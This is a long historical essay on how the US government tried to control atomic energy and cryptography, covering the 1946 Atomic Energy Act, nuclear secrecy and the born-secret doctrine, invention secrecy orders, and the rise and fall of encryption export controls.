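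The Act also let researchers use patented inventions for nuclear research without paying. For example, a physicist could build a copy of a patented cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments, but a rival manufacturer could not build copies to sell to physicists. For peaceful uses of atomic energy, the Act kept patents but allowed the Commission to make their owners license them for a reasonable royalty.

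A board of the Commission's own employees considered claims for compensation. It took account of how useful and new the invention was, how much the government had paid towards developing it, and how much anyone had used it. A dissatisfied inventor could appeal to a federal court, but the court had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. Owners of seized property had a stronger position, because they immediately received half of what the Commission offered and could sue for more.

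Newman and Miller argue that inventors lost little of practical value, because only the government could lawfully use machines for making plutonium, and an older statute already allowed it to use a patented invention and let a court set the price. They are largely right about existing law, but they understate what inventors gave up. Under the new rules, the government was the only customer and also made the first decision about the price. An engineer with a good idea for a reactor could expect an award, but not the chance to build a business on it.

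### The Commission and its powers

The President appointed the Commission's five members with the Senate's consent, and they could hold no other job. A general manager ran its daily business. The Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants, contracts, patents and technical information, and it could buy land, condemn property, inspect laboratories, summon witnesses and write safety rules. It needed the owner's consent to search for uranium on private land, but not to inspect a deposit.

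The armed forces kept some influence. An officer had to head the Commission's division of military application. If the Military Liaison Committee disagreed with a decision, it could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the President. Each year the President decided how much fissionable material the Commission would make, and the Commission needed his consent at least once a year to keep making bombs. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that under Truman the civilian Commission kept physical custody of almost the whole stockpile. A joint congressional committee of nine senators and nine representatives had the right to know what the Commission was doing.

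Anyone who wilfully owned a forbidden plant or held fissionable material without permission could face five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the offender meant to harm the United States, a jury could recommend death or life imprisonment. The same maximum applied to passing on Restricted Data with that intent. Building or using an atomic device without a licence carried a maximum of two years in prison.

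The Act's opening section nevertheless includes "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims. Congress probably meant this seriously, because several clauses follow from it. The Commission had to offer licences to more than one company, had to refuse or restrict any licence that would foster a monopoly, and could require each licensee to share technical data that would help others enter the field. Congress seems to have imagined the state owning the dangerous material while private companies competed to find uses for it.

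Those clauses had little to apply to, because the licensing rules excluded reactors, the most valuable use. Meanwhile, the contractors were learning the technology at public expense. General Electric could develop atomic power in a government laboratory, but a rival without a contract had no lawful way to get the same experience with reactors of that size. The state had prevented a private monopoly over the material, but it had also given a few large firms an early lead in know-how.

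### A company that wanted to build a power reactor

Suppose an electricity company in Ohio decided early in 1947 to build a reactor and sell the power. It would probably have planned to use natural uranium, which is more than 99 percent uranium-238. As the reactor ran, some of the uranium-238 would have absorbed neutrons and become plutonium. The government built the Hanford reactors to make plutonium this way, but a power reactor with the same fuel also makes it.

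The company would first have needed uranium. Section 5 required a licence to buy it, and the Commission could have refused one because it wanted the uranium for its own reactors. The company might have got a licence if supplies were plentiful.

Section 4 of the Atomic Energy Act would have barred a private company from owning a power reactor. Because the reactor made plutonium, it was legally a facility for producing fissionable material, which only the Commission could own. The Act exempted research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, but a reactor large enough to supply a city would almost certainly have been too big to qualify. The company's supplier would also have needed a licence to manufacture the reactor.

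Section 7 covered devices that use atomic energy, but section 7(a) forbade the Commission to license any such activity if it also produced fissionable material, except as sections 3 and 4 allowed. The company's lawyers therefore could not have obtained a licence by arguing that it was selling electricity and had no interest in plutonium. The Commission had no discretion to grant one, even if all five commissioners had wanted a private atomic power industry.

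Fuelling the reactor with nearly pure uranium-235 would have produced hardly any plutonium, but the Commission owned all of that uranium too, and the limit on how much an applicant could hold would probably have left a large power station short of fuel. Before issuing the first licence for any new use, the Commission also had to send a report on the use's likely social, economic and international effects through the President to Congress, then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. The licence would have been for a limited period, and the Commission could have revoked it.

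The company's engineers would have had trouble even designing the reactor, because Restricted Data included information about using fissionable material to produce power. To receive a licence or a research contract, the company had to agree that no employee would see such data until the FBI had investigated that person and the Commission had approved their access.

The company could still have lawfully sought a contract to do research or run a government plant, as General Electric did. It could also have bought electricity, because section 7(d) allowed the Commission to sell surplus energy from its reactors to private utilities for resale at a reasonable price. The company could therefore have supplied atomic power to its customers in 1947 if the Commission had produced any to sell, but it could not have owned the reactor until Congress opened the industry to private owners in 1954.

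### The British version

Britain passed its own Atomic Energy Act in November 1946. It made an existing minister, the Minister of Supply, responsible for atomic energy instead of creating a commission. The minister could inspect premises, force owners to sell uranium and atomic plant, forbid people to produce or use atomic energy without a licence, and restrict information about atomic plants. The law did not automatically transfer all fissionable material to the state, and it had no death penalty.

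In practice, this probably left a British company little more room than an American one, even though the minister had discretion that the American commissioners lacked. The government ran the only serious atomic programme in Britain, and in 1948 it also took over the electricity companies, which would have been the natural customers for a private reactor.

### Which conditions held

The government had paid for almost the entire American programme, so no private investor had to approve the new arrangement. The technology was also unusually easy to control, because a reactor needed uranium and a bomb needed the output of a few enormous plants that the government already owned and guarded. The experts were concentrated in the project's laboratories and contractors, but this also gave them influence, which they used to defeat the first bill in 1945.

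After Hiroshima, almost everyone believed atomic energy was dangerous. Groves and Szilard disagreed about nearly everything else in the May-Johnson bill, but neither thought private companies should be free to make plutonium. Without this agreement, Congress, which was protective of patents, would probably not have abolished them in a whole field of industry.

Some firms already dealt in radioactive materials, but they were weak, and none had a business that depended on private ownership of reactors. The Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh had extracted radium from Colorado ore before the First World War, and other firms sold radium for cancer treatment and luminous watch dials. Potters and glassmakers used uranium as a colouring. There were also private patents on atomic devices. Congress accommodated these interests by exempting unimportant quantities of ore from licensing, respecting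 existing claims on public land and paying for what it took. The Act's definitions covered uranium ore but not the natural radium extracted from it.

Secrecy was weaker than it looked, because physicists had published the discovery of fission in 1939 and Soviet spies had already obtained much of what the Act was meant to protect. In December 1946 an American codebreaker decrypted part of a wartime Soviet message that listed scientists at Los Alamos, but very few people in the government knew about the decryption.

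The absence of a close rival was the least secure condition. Congress passed the Act while American diplomats were still proposing international control at the United Nations, and many people in Washington assumed the country had a long lead. The Soviet Union started its first reactor on 25 December 1946, a week before the Commission began operating.

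## Can a government keep a new field of knowledge secret?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted what people could say about atomic energy as well as what they could own. Physicists had begun to censor themselves in 1939, before any government asked them to.

### The physicists' silence

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who later campaigned against the May-Johnson bill, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He imagined a neutron striking an atom and releasing more than one new neutron, which would then strike other atoms. He did not know which atoms would behave this way. German chemists found a candidate in December 1938, when they discovered that neutrons split uranium, and the news was public by January 1939.

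Physicists did not yet know whether each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. In February 1939 Szilard began asking them not to publish their results on this question, so that German scientists could not use the findings. Alex Wellerstein, the historian of nuclear secrecy, says in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish scientists but not Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research.

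Joliot-Curie's team published two articles in March and April. The second reported an average of 3.5 neutrons per fission. This was one too many, but it still led to the correct conclusion that a chain reaction was possible. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later and started a secret project in the war office. *New report* (2015), a summary by the AI research institute MIRI of Katja Grace's longer study of Szilard, says Joliot-Curie's article caused several powers to start weapons programmes.

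If the French had not published their article, someone else would probably have measured the neutrons from fission before long. Once they had heard about fission, Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939.

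Fermi and Joliot-Curie wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for, which Ord regards as a conflict of interest. Niels Bohr objected to secrecy because he thought science should be completely open and stand above national disputes. Physics Today (1976) adds that even the scientists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their work traditionally abhorred secrecy, because they thought interfering with open criticism would corrupt science as well as slow it down.

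In 1940 American physicists found a way to delay publishing sensitive papers while letting authors keep the credit for their discoveries. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the arrangement to an April meeting of the government's Advisory Committee on Uranium, which had no interest in controlling publication. An admiral observing the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to read papers on fission before journals printed them. The committee sent sensitive papers to a small number of researchers and promised to publish them later under their original dates. For example, the Berkeley chemists and physicists who discovered plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. Inference (2021) notes that the details appeared in 1946, with a statement that the authors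 had held them back voluntarily.

The government took over this system of secrecy gradually. According to Wellerstein, individuals first censored themselves, then journals reviewed papers, then a civilian research agency imposed secrecy, and by 1943 the Army was in control. Most of the people who built the system expected it to end soon after the war.

### What the silence achieved

The physicists withheld two especially important papers in 1940. One, by Fermi, showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. German scientists rejected graphite and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water, a much scarcer alternative. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) presents this choice as an immediate effect of the publication ban.

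The ban deserves less credit than that. Quist and Ord both explain that the Germans had measured graphite themselves and got the wrong answer, so the American paper could only have helped them notice their mistake. Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it. They might have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize.

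In the other paper, Louis Turner of Princeton proposed that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, which turned out to be plutonium. Quist thinks the paper, if published, might have led German scientists to try plutonium in a weapon. According to Ord, the Germans worked out the idea independently that July, about two months after the Americans did. Meanwhile, Berkeley scientists had published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and the British government protested through its embassy. No rival power seems to have noticed the article at the time.

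Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. She added that they may have made little difference in the end, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Ord does not estimate the overall effect but asks which secrets mattered. One of the most important was that a bomb was feasible. A government that did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. On Ord's account, the United States could not use the bomb without revealing that it was feasible, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme after Hiroshima.

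The lack of publications had already revealed part of the secret. American journals published so little about the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941 that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. He wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. Ord is unsure whether the Americans could realistically have avoided revealing this.

Secrecy also slowed the American programme. In 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was practical, but Lyman Briggs, who chaired the Advisory Committee on Uranium, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Quist thinks that Briggs's and Breit's secretiveness probably delayed the American bomb significantly. Szilard told senators in December 1945 that compartmentalization, telling researchers only what they needed for their own task, had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could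 separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. He believed the country could otherwise have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe. He was speculating and had quarrelled with the Army for years, but he had also done more than anyone else to start the secrecy.

### What the Smyth Report disclosed

General Groves knew that the Manhattan Project's scientists would scatter after the war and that some of their knowledge would leak. He commissioned a public account of the project from Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, and the government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth described how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. He left out central problems of bomb design and some other technical details.

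The Smyth Report told scientists what they could safely discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed the rest. In *Restricted Data*, his 2021 history of American nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein writes that "disclosure could be a form of control as well" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' review). He also argues that Smyth wrote mostly about basic physics and high-level decisions, a point highlighted in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of the book (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023). Readers therefore learned much less about the work of the chemists, metallurgists and engineers, which contained the secrets the government valued most.

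The Soviet Union already knew much of what was in the report from its spies, and used it mainly to check their information. It learned one new thing from a correction. The censors had meant to leave out a sentence about a problem in running reactors, but it appeared in the first version, so they cut it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

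Physicists could also work out more than Smyth had told them. A 2012 article in Physics Today describes a group that wrote a book about the bomb and submitted it to McGraw-Hill in early 1946. They said any physicist could have reached the same results from Smyth's report and recent journals. It was unclear whether the government could stop publication, because wartime press censorship had been voluntary. Congress passed a much stricter law that summer.

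### How information becomes Restricted Data, and how it gets out

The 1946 Act defined Restricted Data as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Senator McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information", but Congress found it too difficult to separate the two.

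Other kinds of information become classified only if an authorised official (Galison counted 4,132 in 2001) decides that they should be and the government owns or controls them. Neither condition applies to Restricted Data. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it, and the government decides only whether to release it. This doctrine is known as "born secret".

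Suppose an engineer with no connection to the government has an original idea about weapon design and writes it down at home. The Act does not forbid her to have the idea, but she commits an offence if she knowingly passes it to someone the government has not authorised. Because she has no clearance, strictly she may not be allowed to keep her own notes.

The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's powers over this information in 1977, is less strict about new ways of enriching uranium. A method stays unclassified until it shows "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities, a stage Quist calls "adolescence". This lets university researchers explore ideas that may come to nothing, but a company loses the freedom to publish just as its process starts to look valuable.

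Since 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary has been able to decide that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. This safeguard is useful but odd, because the information was already secret under the law.

In 1954 Congress also relaxed the test for releasing information. The 1946 Act had let the Commission publish data only if doing so would not adversely affect national defence and security. The revised Act lowered the standard to "undue risk", which allowed officials to weigh a small danger against the benefits of publication. It also required them to review their decisions continuously. Congress wanted companies to build power reactors, and from 1955 a company could get a permit to see Restricted Data about civil uses if its staff had the necessary clearances.

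Galison traces how the government released information on electromagnetic separation, one of the methods used at Oak Ridge. In 1946 it released the physics of electrical discharges in a vacuum, along with some of the control circuits. In 1947 it released the physics of the separation process itself, without the production details. By 1952 people could publish the engineering design and performance of a single unit, provided they didn't identify it as part of the plant. The government kept the price of highly enriched uranium secret until 1955, presumably because it offered clues about the process. The price was about $25,000 a kilogram, compared with about $40 for ordinary uranium metal.

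Between 1955 and 1978 the government published some information that gave other countries more help towards nuclear weapons than it had expected. It couldn't put the information back into the Restricted Data category, and India's nuclear explosion in 1974 increased concern about these releases. In 1981 Congress therefore let the Department of Energy restrict some information that was no longer classified.

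### When private people produced the secret

The Commission's first clash with a publisher came in March 1950, when *Scientific American* was printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war. The Commission asked the magazine to remove several sentences. The magazine agreed, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed, along with the printing plates for those passages. Bethe was known to be scrupulous about secrets. According to *Inference*, the Commission thought it was revealing that a man like Bethe was writing on the subject at all.

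The gas centrifuge was a more serious problem because it had commercial value. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier atoms move outwards. American scientists tried the method during the war but gave it up. After the war Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer held prisoner in the Soviet Union, developed a far more efficient version, although he had never seen a centrifuge. The Soviet authorities released him in 1956. The following year he attended a conference in the Netherlands, realised that his design was better than any other presented there, and went to work in the industry.

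In the 1960s the Commission gave four American companies permits to do private research on centrifuges. It later asked all four to stop, and they did, probably because they depended on the Commission for permits and information. American officials also tried to get Germany and the Netherlands to apply similar secrecy rules, but the key design, Zippe's centrifuge, had come out of the Soviet Union, and the United States had never controlled it. Iran later enriched uranium with modified versions of that design.

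Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist, resisted secrecy more strongly. He was working with KMS Industries, the parent company of KMS Fusion, on using lasers to produce controlled fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. In 1969 he applied for three patents, and the government told him that his work was classified. Scientists in the hydrogen bomb programme had already had the same ideas in secret. Brueckner then filed about a dozen more applications. Wellerstein points out that the secrecy helped his case, because he could argue that he had reached the ideas independently and perhaps first. He and the Commission eventually compromised. Inference says his ideas do not appear to have led to any breakthrough in fusion, and in the 1990s the government released most of its own secret research in the field.

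The one case that went to court began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist and activist, had little training in physics, no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data. Wilson (2021) recounts in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that Morland had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb.

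The magazine refused to withdraw the article, so the government sued Morland, his editors and the publisher. A federal district court issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication while the case continued. To justify the injunction, the government had to argue that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous, which confirmed much of what it wanted to hide. After essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, the government dropped the case, the injunction ended and the article came out.

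Quist describes this as the only time the government has gone to court against a private party who refused to keep Restricted Data secret. The government withdrew, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. Michael Falcone, a scholar in the roundtable, thinks officials have often acted from weakness because they knew the courts could dismantle the whole system.

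On 26 June 2001, the government again used its power over private information when the Secretary of Energy ruled that some privately produced information about a laser process for enriching uranium was Restricted Data. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed the process. The ruling was the first of its kind under the 1998 regulation and, according to FAS, still the most recent as of 2021. It allowed people to share this information only with others who had government authorisation, but it did not ban the process itself.

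The born-secret doctrine has therefore worked mainly through cooperation, since companies had good reason to accept the Commission's requests if they wanted to work in the nuclear business. A magazine trying to challenge nuclear secrecy had good reason to refuse them.

### Did the United States classify "entire branches of physics"?

The investor Marc Andreessen said in 2024 that American officials discussing AI had told him the government classified "entire branches of physics" during the Cold War. Jonathan Hunt, a historian of nuclear policy, gives the idea some support, writing in the roundtable that scientists and officials came to classify "whole branches of natural knowledge". The record of what the government kept secret and what it released is more mixed.

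| Subject | What was closed | What was open or later released |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of fission | Several papers from 1940; some measurements were still secret in 1950 | The discovery itself; much basic physics and chemistry in 1946 |
| Power reactors | Restricted Data under the 1946 Act | Available to companies with permits from 1955; much of it later public |
| Uranium enrichment | Methods that work well enough to be useful | Early-stage ideas; most of electromagnetic separation by 1952 |
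| Controlled fusion | The American research programme until 1958 | Presented at an international conference in 1958 |
| Laser fusion | Work that overlapped with the hydrogen bomb | Most of the research in the 1990s |
| Weapon design | Nearly everything from the start | A limited amount; much is still secret |

Controlled fusion before 1958 is the best evidence that a government can keep a new field of knowledge secret. It was a recognisable field of physics with a peaceful purpose, yet a physicist needed a clearance just to attend a seminar on it at Los Alamos. But the Soviet Union and Britain were doing similar work, and when all three countries presented their research in Geneva in 1958, the Americans had more to learn from the Soviet scientists than to teach them. Secrecy had kept the field out of American universities but had not stopped the Soviet Union, the country's main rival, from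 developing it.

Most of the other closed subjects were technologies. Weapon design and uranium enrichment draw on chemistry, engineering and several branches of physics, but neither is itself a branch of physics. The government did withhold some basic science. In 1950, for example, a physicist could say that a neutron striking certain kinds of uranium or plutonium might release a gamma ray, but not how likely this was. Physicists elsewhere could fill that gap in the published data by doing the measurement themselves.

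The number of secret documents can exaggerate how much important scientific knowledge is secret. Galison estimates that classified writing in the United States is five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries, but his figure includes military plans, intelligence and much else besides science. The nuclear part is still enormous. In 1995 the Department of Energy had about 280 million classified pages, which its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to read. Wellerstein says most people would find the vast majority of today's nuclear secrets impossibly banal, and the FAS review also says that nobody wants many of them.

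The claim is therefore exaggerated. The United States classified one field of peaceful physics for several years and has kept a set of weapons technologies classified for decades. Scientists with clearances continued the research in all these fields inside government laboratories.

Wellerstein also describes incomplete control. In his account, officials improvised the secrecy system, argued about it constantly and never found a stable line between dangerous and harmless knowledge. But he thinks such a system is much easier to create than to dismantle. The FAS reviewer, who observed the declassifications of the 1990s firsthand, believes Wellerstein underrates them. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a complete list of American nuclear tests and the size of the plutonium and enriched uranium stockpiles. The reviewer concludes that a determined official can accomplish a great deal, but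 accepts that O'Leary's successors mostly returned to the old habits of secrecy.

### Facts, know-how and materials

Even a fully informed rival needed years to build an atomic bomb. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush told President Truman that sharing scientific knowledge would not give away the secret of the bomb, because the secret was mostly in the construction details and manufacturing processes. He also doubted that the government could keep scientific facts from the Soviet Union without keeping them from most American scientists.

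Some of the knowledge Bush had in mind could be written down in blueprints, but much of it was tacit. In an example the roundtable quotes from the historian Michael Gordin, Soviet engineers sometimes had full American details for a part, but Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones, so the engineers had to establish the properties of their own materials before they could use the information. Tacit knowledge is harder to steal than a document, but an expert can take it across a border, as Zippe did in 1956.

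The largest obstacle to building an atomic bomb was getting the fissionable material. According to Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's cost, about 80 percent went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced it, and only 4 percent on the design laboratory at Los Alamos. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory warned during the war that nobody could keep the underlying ideas secret and that many countries could make bombs if they got fissionable material, as CERN Courier recounts. After the war, Oppenheimer argued for a system that relied more on controlling nuclear materials than on controlling documents.

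Controlling materials probably works better than secrecy, because inspectors can still find a large enrichment plant after the knowledge of how to build one has spread. But the two approaches are connected, because how hard the material is to make depends on what people know. Ord estimates that the centrifuges small teams developed after the war were about fifty times more efficient than other methods of separating uranium, and most of the improvements used existing engineering techniques. Each such advance makes a plant cheaper, so a government that controls materials also has a reason to keep enrichment methods secret.

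Wellerstein thinks nuclear weapons should have been very easy to control from a technical standpoint, because governments could have controlled the enrichment plants even if every secret had leaked. He attributes their failure to do so to politics.

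## What happened when the United States tried to contain cryptography?

To contain cryptography, a government has to control people and what they publish, and in 1970 the United States looked well placed to do this. The National Security Agency (NSA) employed most of the Americans who understood the subject, and few people outside government knew what the agency did. Vermeer describes encryption before the 1970s as solely the government's business, with no real commercial use. A few firms sold cipher machines, mainly to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought one of the best known, Crypto AG of Switzerland, which kept selling other countries machines whose messages the two agencies could read.

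Thirty years later, American companies could sell strong encryption to most of the world, and anyone could post it on the internet.

### Public-key cryptography and its two discoveries

The ciphers of 1970 required the sender and receiver to share a secret key before they could communicate. An embassy can get its keys by courier, but a bank can't send a courier to every customer. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each person two mathematically linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it.

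The best-known version is RSA, named after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Suppose Alice picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 and the number 3. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

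Her private key is 7. She used her two primes to calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then chose 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could find the 7 too. Splitting 33 is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to split a 600-digit number.

British government staff made these discoveries first. James Ellis of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised essentially the RSA method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

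Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford knew nothing of GCHQ's work when they published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, along with the method Williamson had found. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman devised RSA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the following year. Secrecy had given GCHQ a lead of about six years on the general idea and four on RSA, but it made little use of either in that time.

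### The Data Encryption Standard and the 1977 letter

The NSA first used its influence over a public standard. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that federal agencies and businesses could use for unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and the Bureau asked the NSA to assess it. An earlier IBM design had used a 128-bit key, but the Data Encryption Standard, published in 1977, used only 56 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could try all of them in roughly a day, and they suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher that only it could break.

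A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM a shorter key was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design. Critics still feared a hidden weakness in the cipher's scrambling tables. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the cipher resisted it surprisingly well. One of IBM's designers then disclosed that the company had known about the method since 1974 and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. The cipher's real weakness was its short key. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

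The standard also gave university researchers a serious modern cipher to study, which can't have been what the NSA wanted.

The next dispute concerned export law. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers about a symposium it was planning. He warned that papers on cryptography might violate the rules on exporting arms, which covered technical information about ciphers. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and the Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative, although Vermeer attributes the warning to the NSA itself. Two of Hellman's students had been due to speak, but on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented their papers himself. The government prosecuted no one. The press portrayed the NSA as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

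The NSA also tried to take over some research funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his work because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. He objected publicly, and the foundation eventually paid.

### The secrecy orders of 1978

In April 1978 the Patent Office sent secrecy orders to two sets of inventors, forbidding them to disclose their inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device. Carl Nicolai of Seattle and three partners had designed a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Davida's chancellor protested, the newspapers took up both cases, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

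The secrecy orders came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which gave the Patent Office the peacetime power that Newman and Miller thought it lacked in 1946. *Invention Secrecy Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that the office rescinded 6,575 wartime orders after 1945, but that nearly 2,400 were in force by 1951.

Patent Office staff screen new applications and refer sensitive ones to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent until the government lifts the order. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. In wartime or a declared national emergency, it continues without renewal. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation from the agency, then sue if they can't agree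 on an amount. Someone who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

The Act applies only to inventions in patent applications, unlike the born-secret doctrine for nuclear information. It therefore poses little risk to a researcher who publishes first. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman applied for their patent in December 1977, four months after *Scientific American* described RSA.

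At the end of September 2018, the Federation of American Scientists counted 5,792 secrecy orders in force, the most in over two decades. Substrate Hub's *Patent Suppression Cross-Reference* gives 6,543 for 2025, but it puts an earlier total in the wrong year, so its newer figure is doubtful. The total is high mainly because agencies renew most orders every year. In fiscal year 2017, the government issued 132 new orders and rescinded 28, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 50 orders a year, out of 600,000 applications.

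Of the 132 new orders in 2017, 39 went to private inventors for work in which the government had no property interest. The Federation calls such orders a constitutional anomaly because they appear to restrict private speech, but as of 2007 nobody had successfully challenged them in court. The government has not released its current criteria for issuing an order.

### Voluntary review

After the setbacks of 1977 and 1978, the NSA began to discuss its concerns publicly. In 1979 it approached academics through the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education, which set up a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review threatened academic freedom.

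Vermeer considers this the most successful period of control, because academics had accepted that the NSA had a legitimate interest and the NSA had accepted limits. But the arrangement relied on goodwill and was designed for university researchers, and in the following decade most of the pressure came from companies.

### Export limits, the Clipper chip and the courts

The government classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed permission to sell strong ones abroad. From 1992 they could easily export software with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke the 40-bit encryption on a message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 idle workstations and a few larger computers. Many American customers also got weak encryption, because companies did not want to maintain separate versions for home and abroad.

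In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. It used a strong, secret cipher designed by the NSA. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it the standard. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone the American government could listen to. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data that identified a chip's key to the police and still use the strong encryption. The government had largely abandoned the chip by 1996, though it continued to offer easier export terms to companies that planned for key escrow in their software.

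Software was even harder to contain. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The rules restricted exporting the code on disk, but in practice people could send the book abroad, where readers could scan it.

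Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged this distinction in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed an arms licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

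In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. Companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and people could post open source code online if they notified the government. As with *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article, the government backed down before a higher court could settle the constitutional question. In April 2000, another appeals court held in a different case that the First Amendment protects source code.

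By then the government had also lost the policy argument. Vermeer dates the start of that defeat to 1996, when a National Academies report that Congress had requested concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

### Why the outcome differed from atomic energy

Cryptography has no physical chokepoint, because anyone with an ordinary computer can run a cipher. Officials partly made up for this by regulating the products of large companies, which had to obey export law. This is probably why the controls restricted Netscape more effectively than they restricted Zimmermann.

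Universities could also discover the important ideas without the government's help. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did not need GCHQ's papers to invent their cipher, so GCHQ's secrecy could not stop them. They had a working cipher as soon as they worked out the mathematics, whereas a physicist who independently thought of a better reactor in 1947 could not lawfully have built it.

Free-speech law gave researchers and programmers a way to resist, but it can't be the whole explanation. The same Constitution applied to nuclear information, yet the born-secret doctrine survived, partly because nuclear companies had good reason not to sue.

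Commercial demand probably decided when the controls ended. They had survived about twenty years of open academic publication, but did not last long once many businesses depended on encryption. The government also had trouble persuading these businesses that encryption was dangerous, because its main worry was losing the ability to read foreign messages, and it could not describe what it was reading without warning the senders.

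### Was the delay worth having?

The controls look less like a failure if their purpose was to slow the spread of encryption. An intelligence agency benefits from every year in which foreign governments, companies and criminals use weak ciphers, and most people use whatever encryption came with their computer. Vermeer thinks the policy very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world. In the decision model, the policy had a low chance of stopping strong encryption but a fairly high chance of delaying it.

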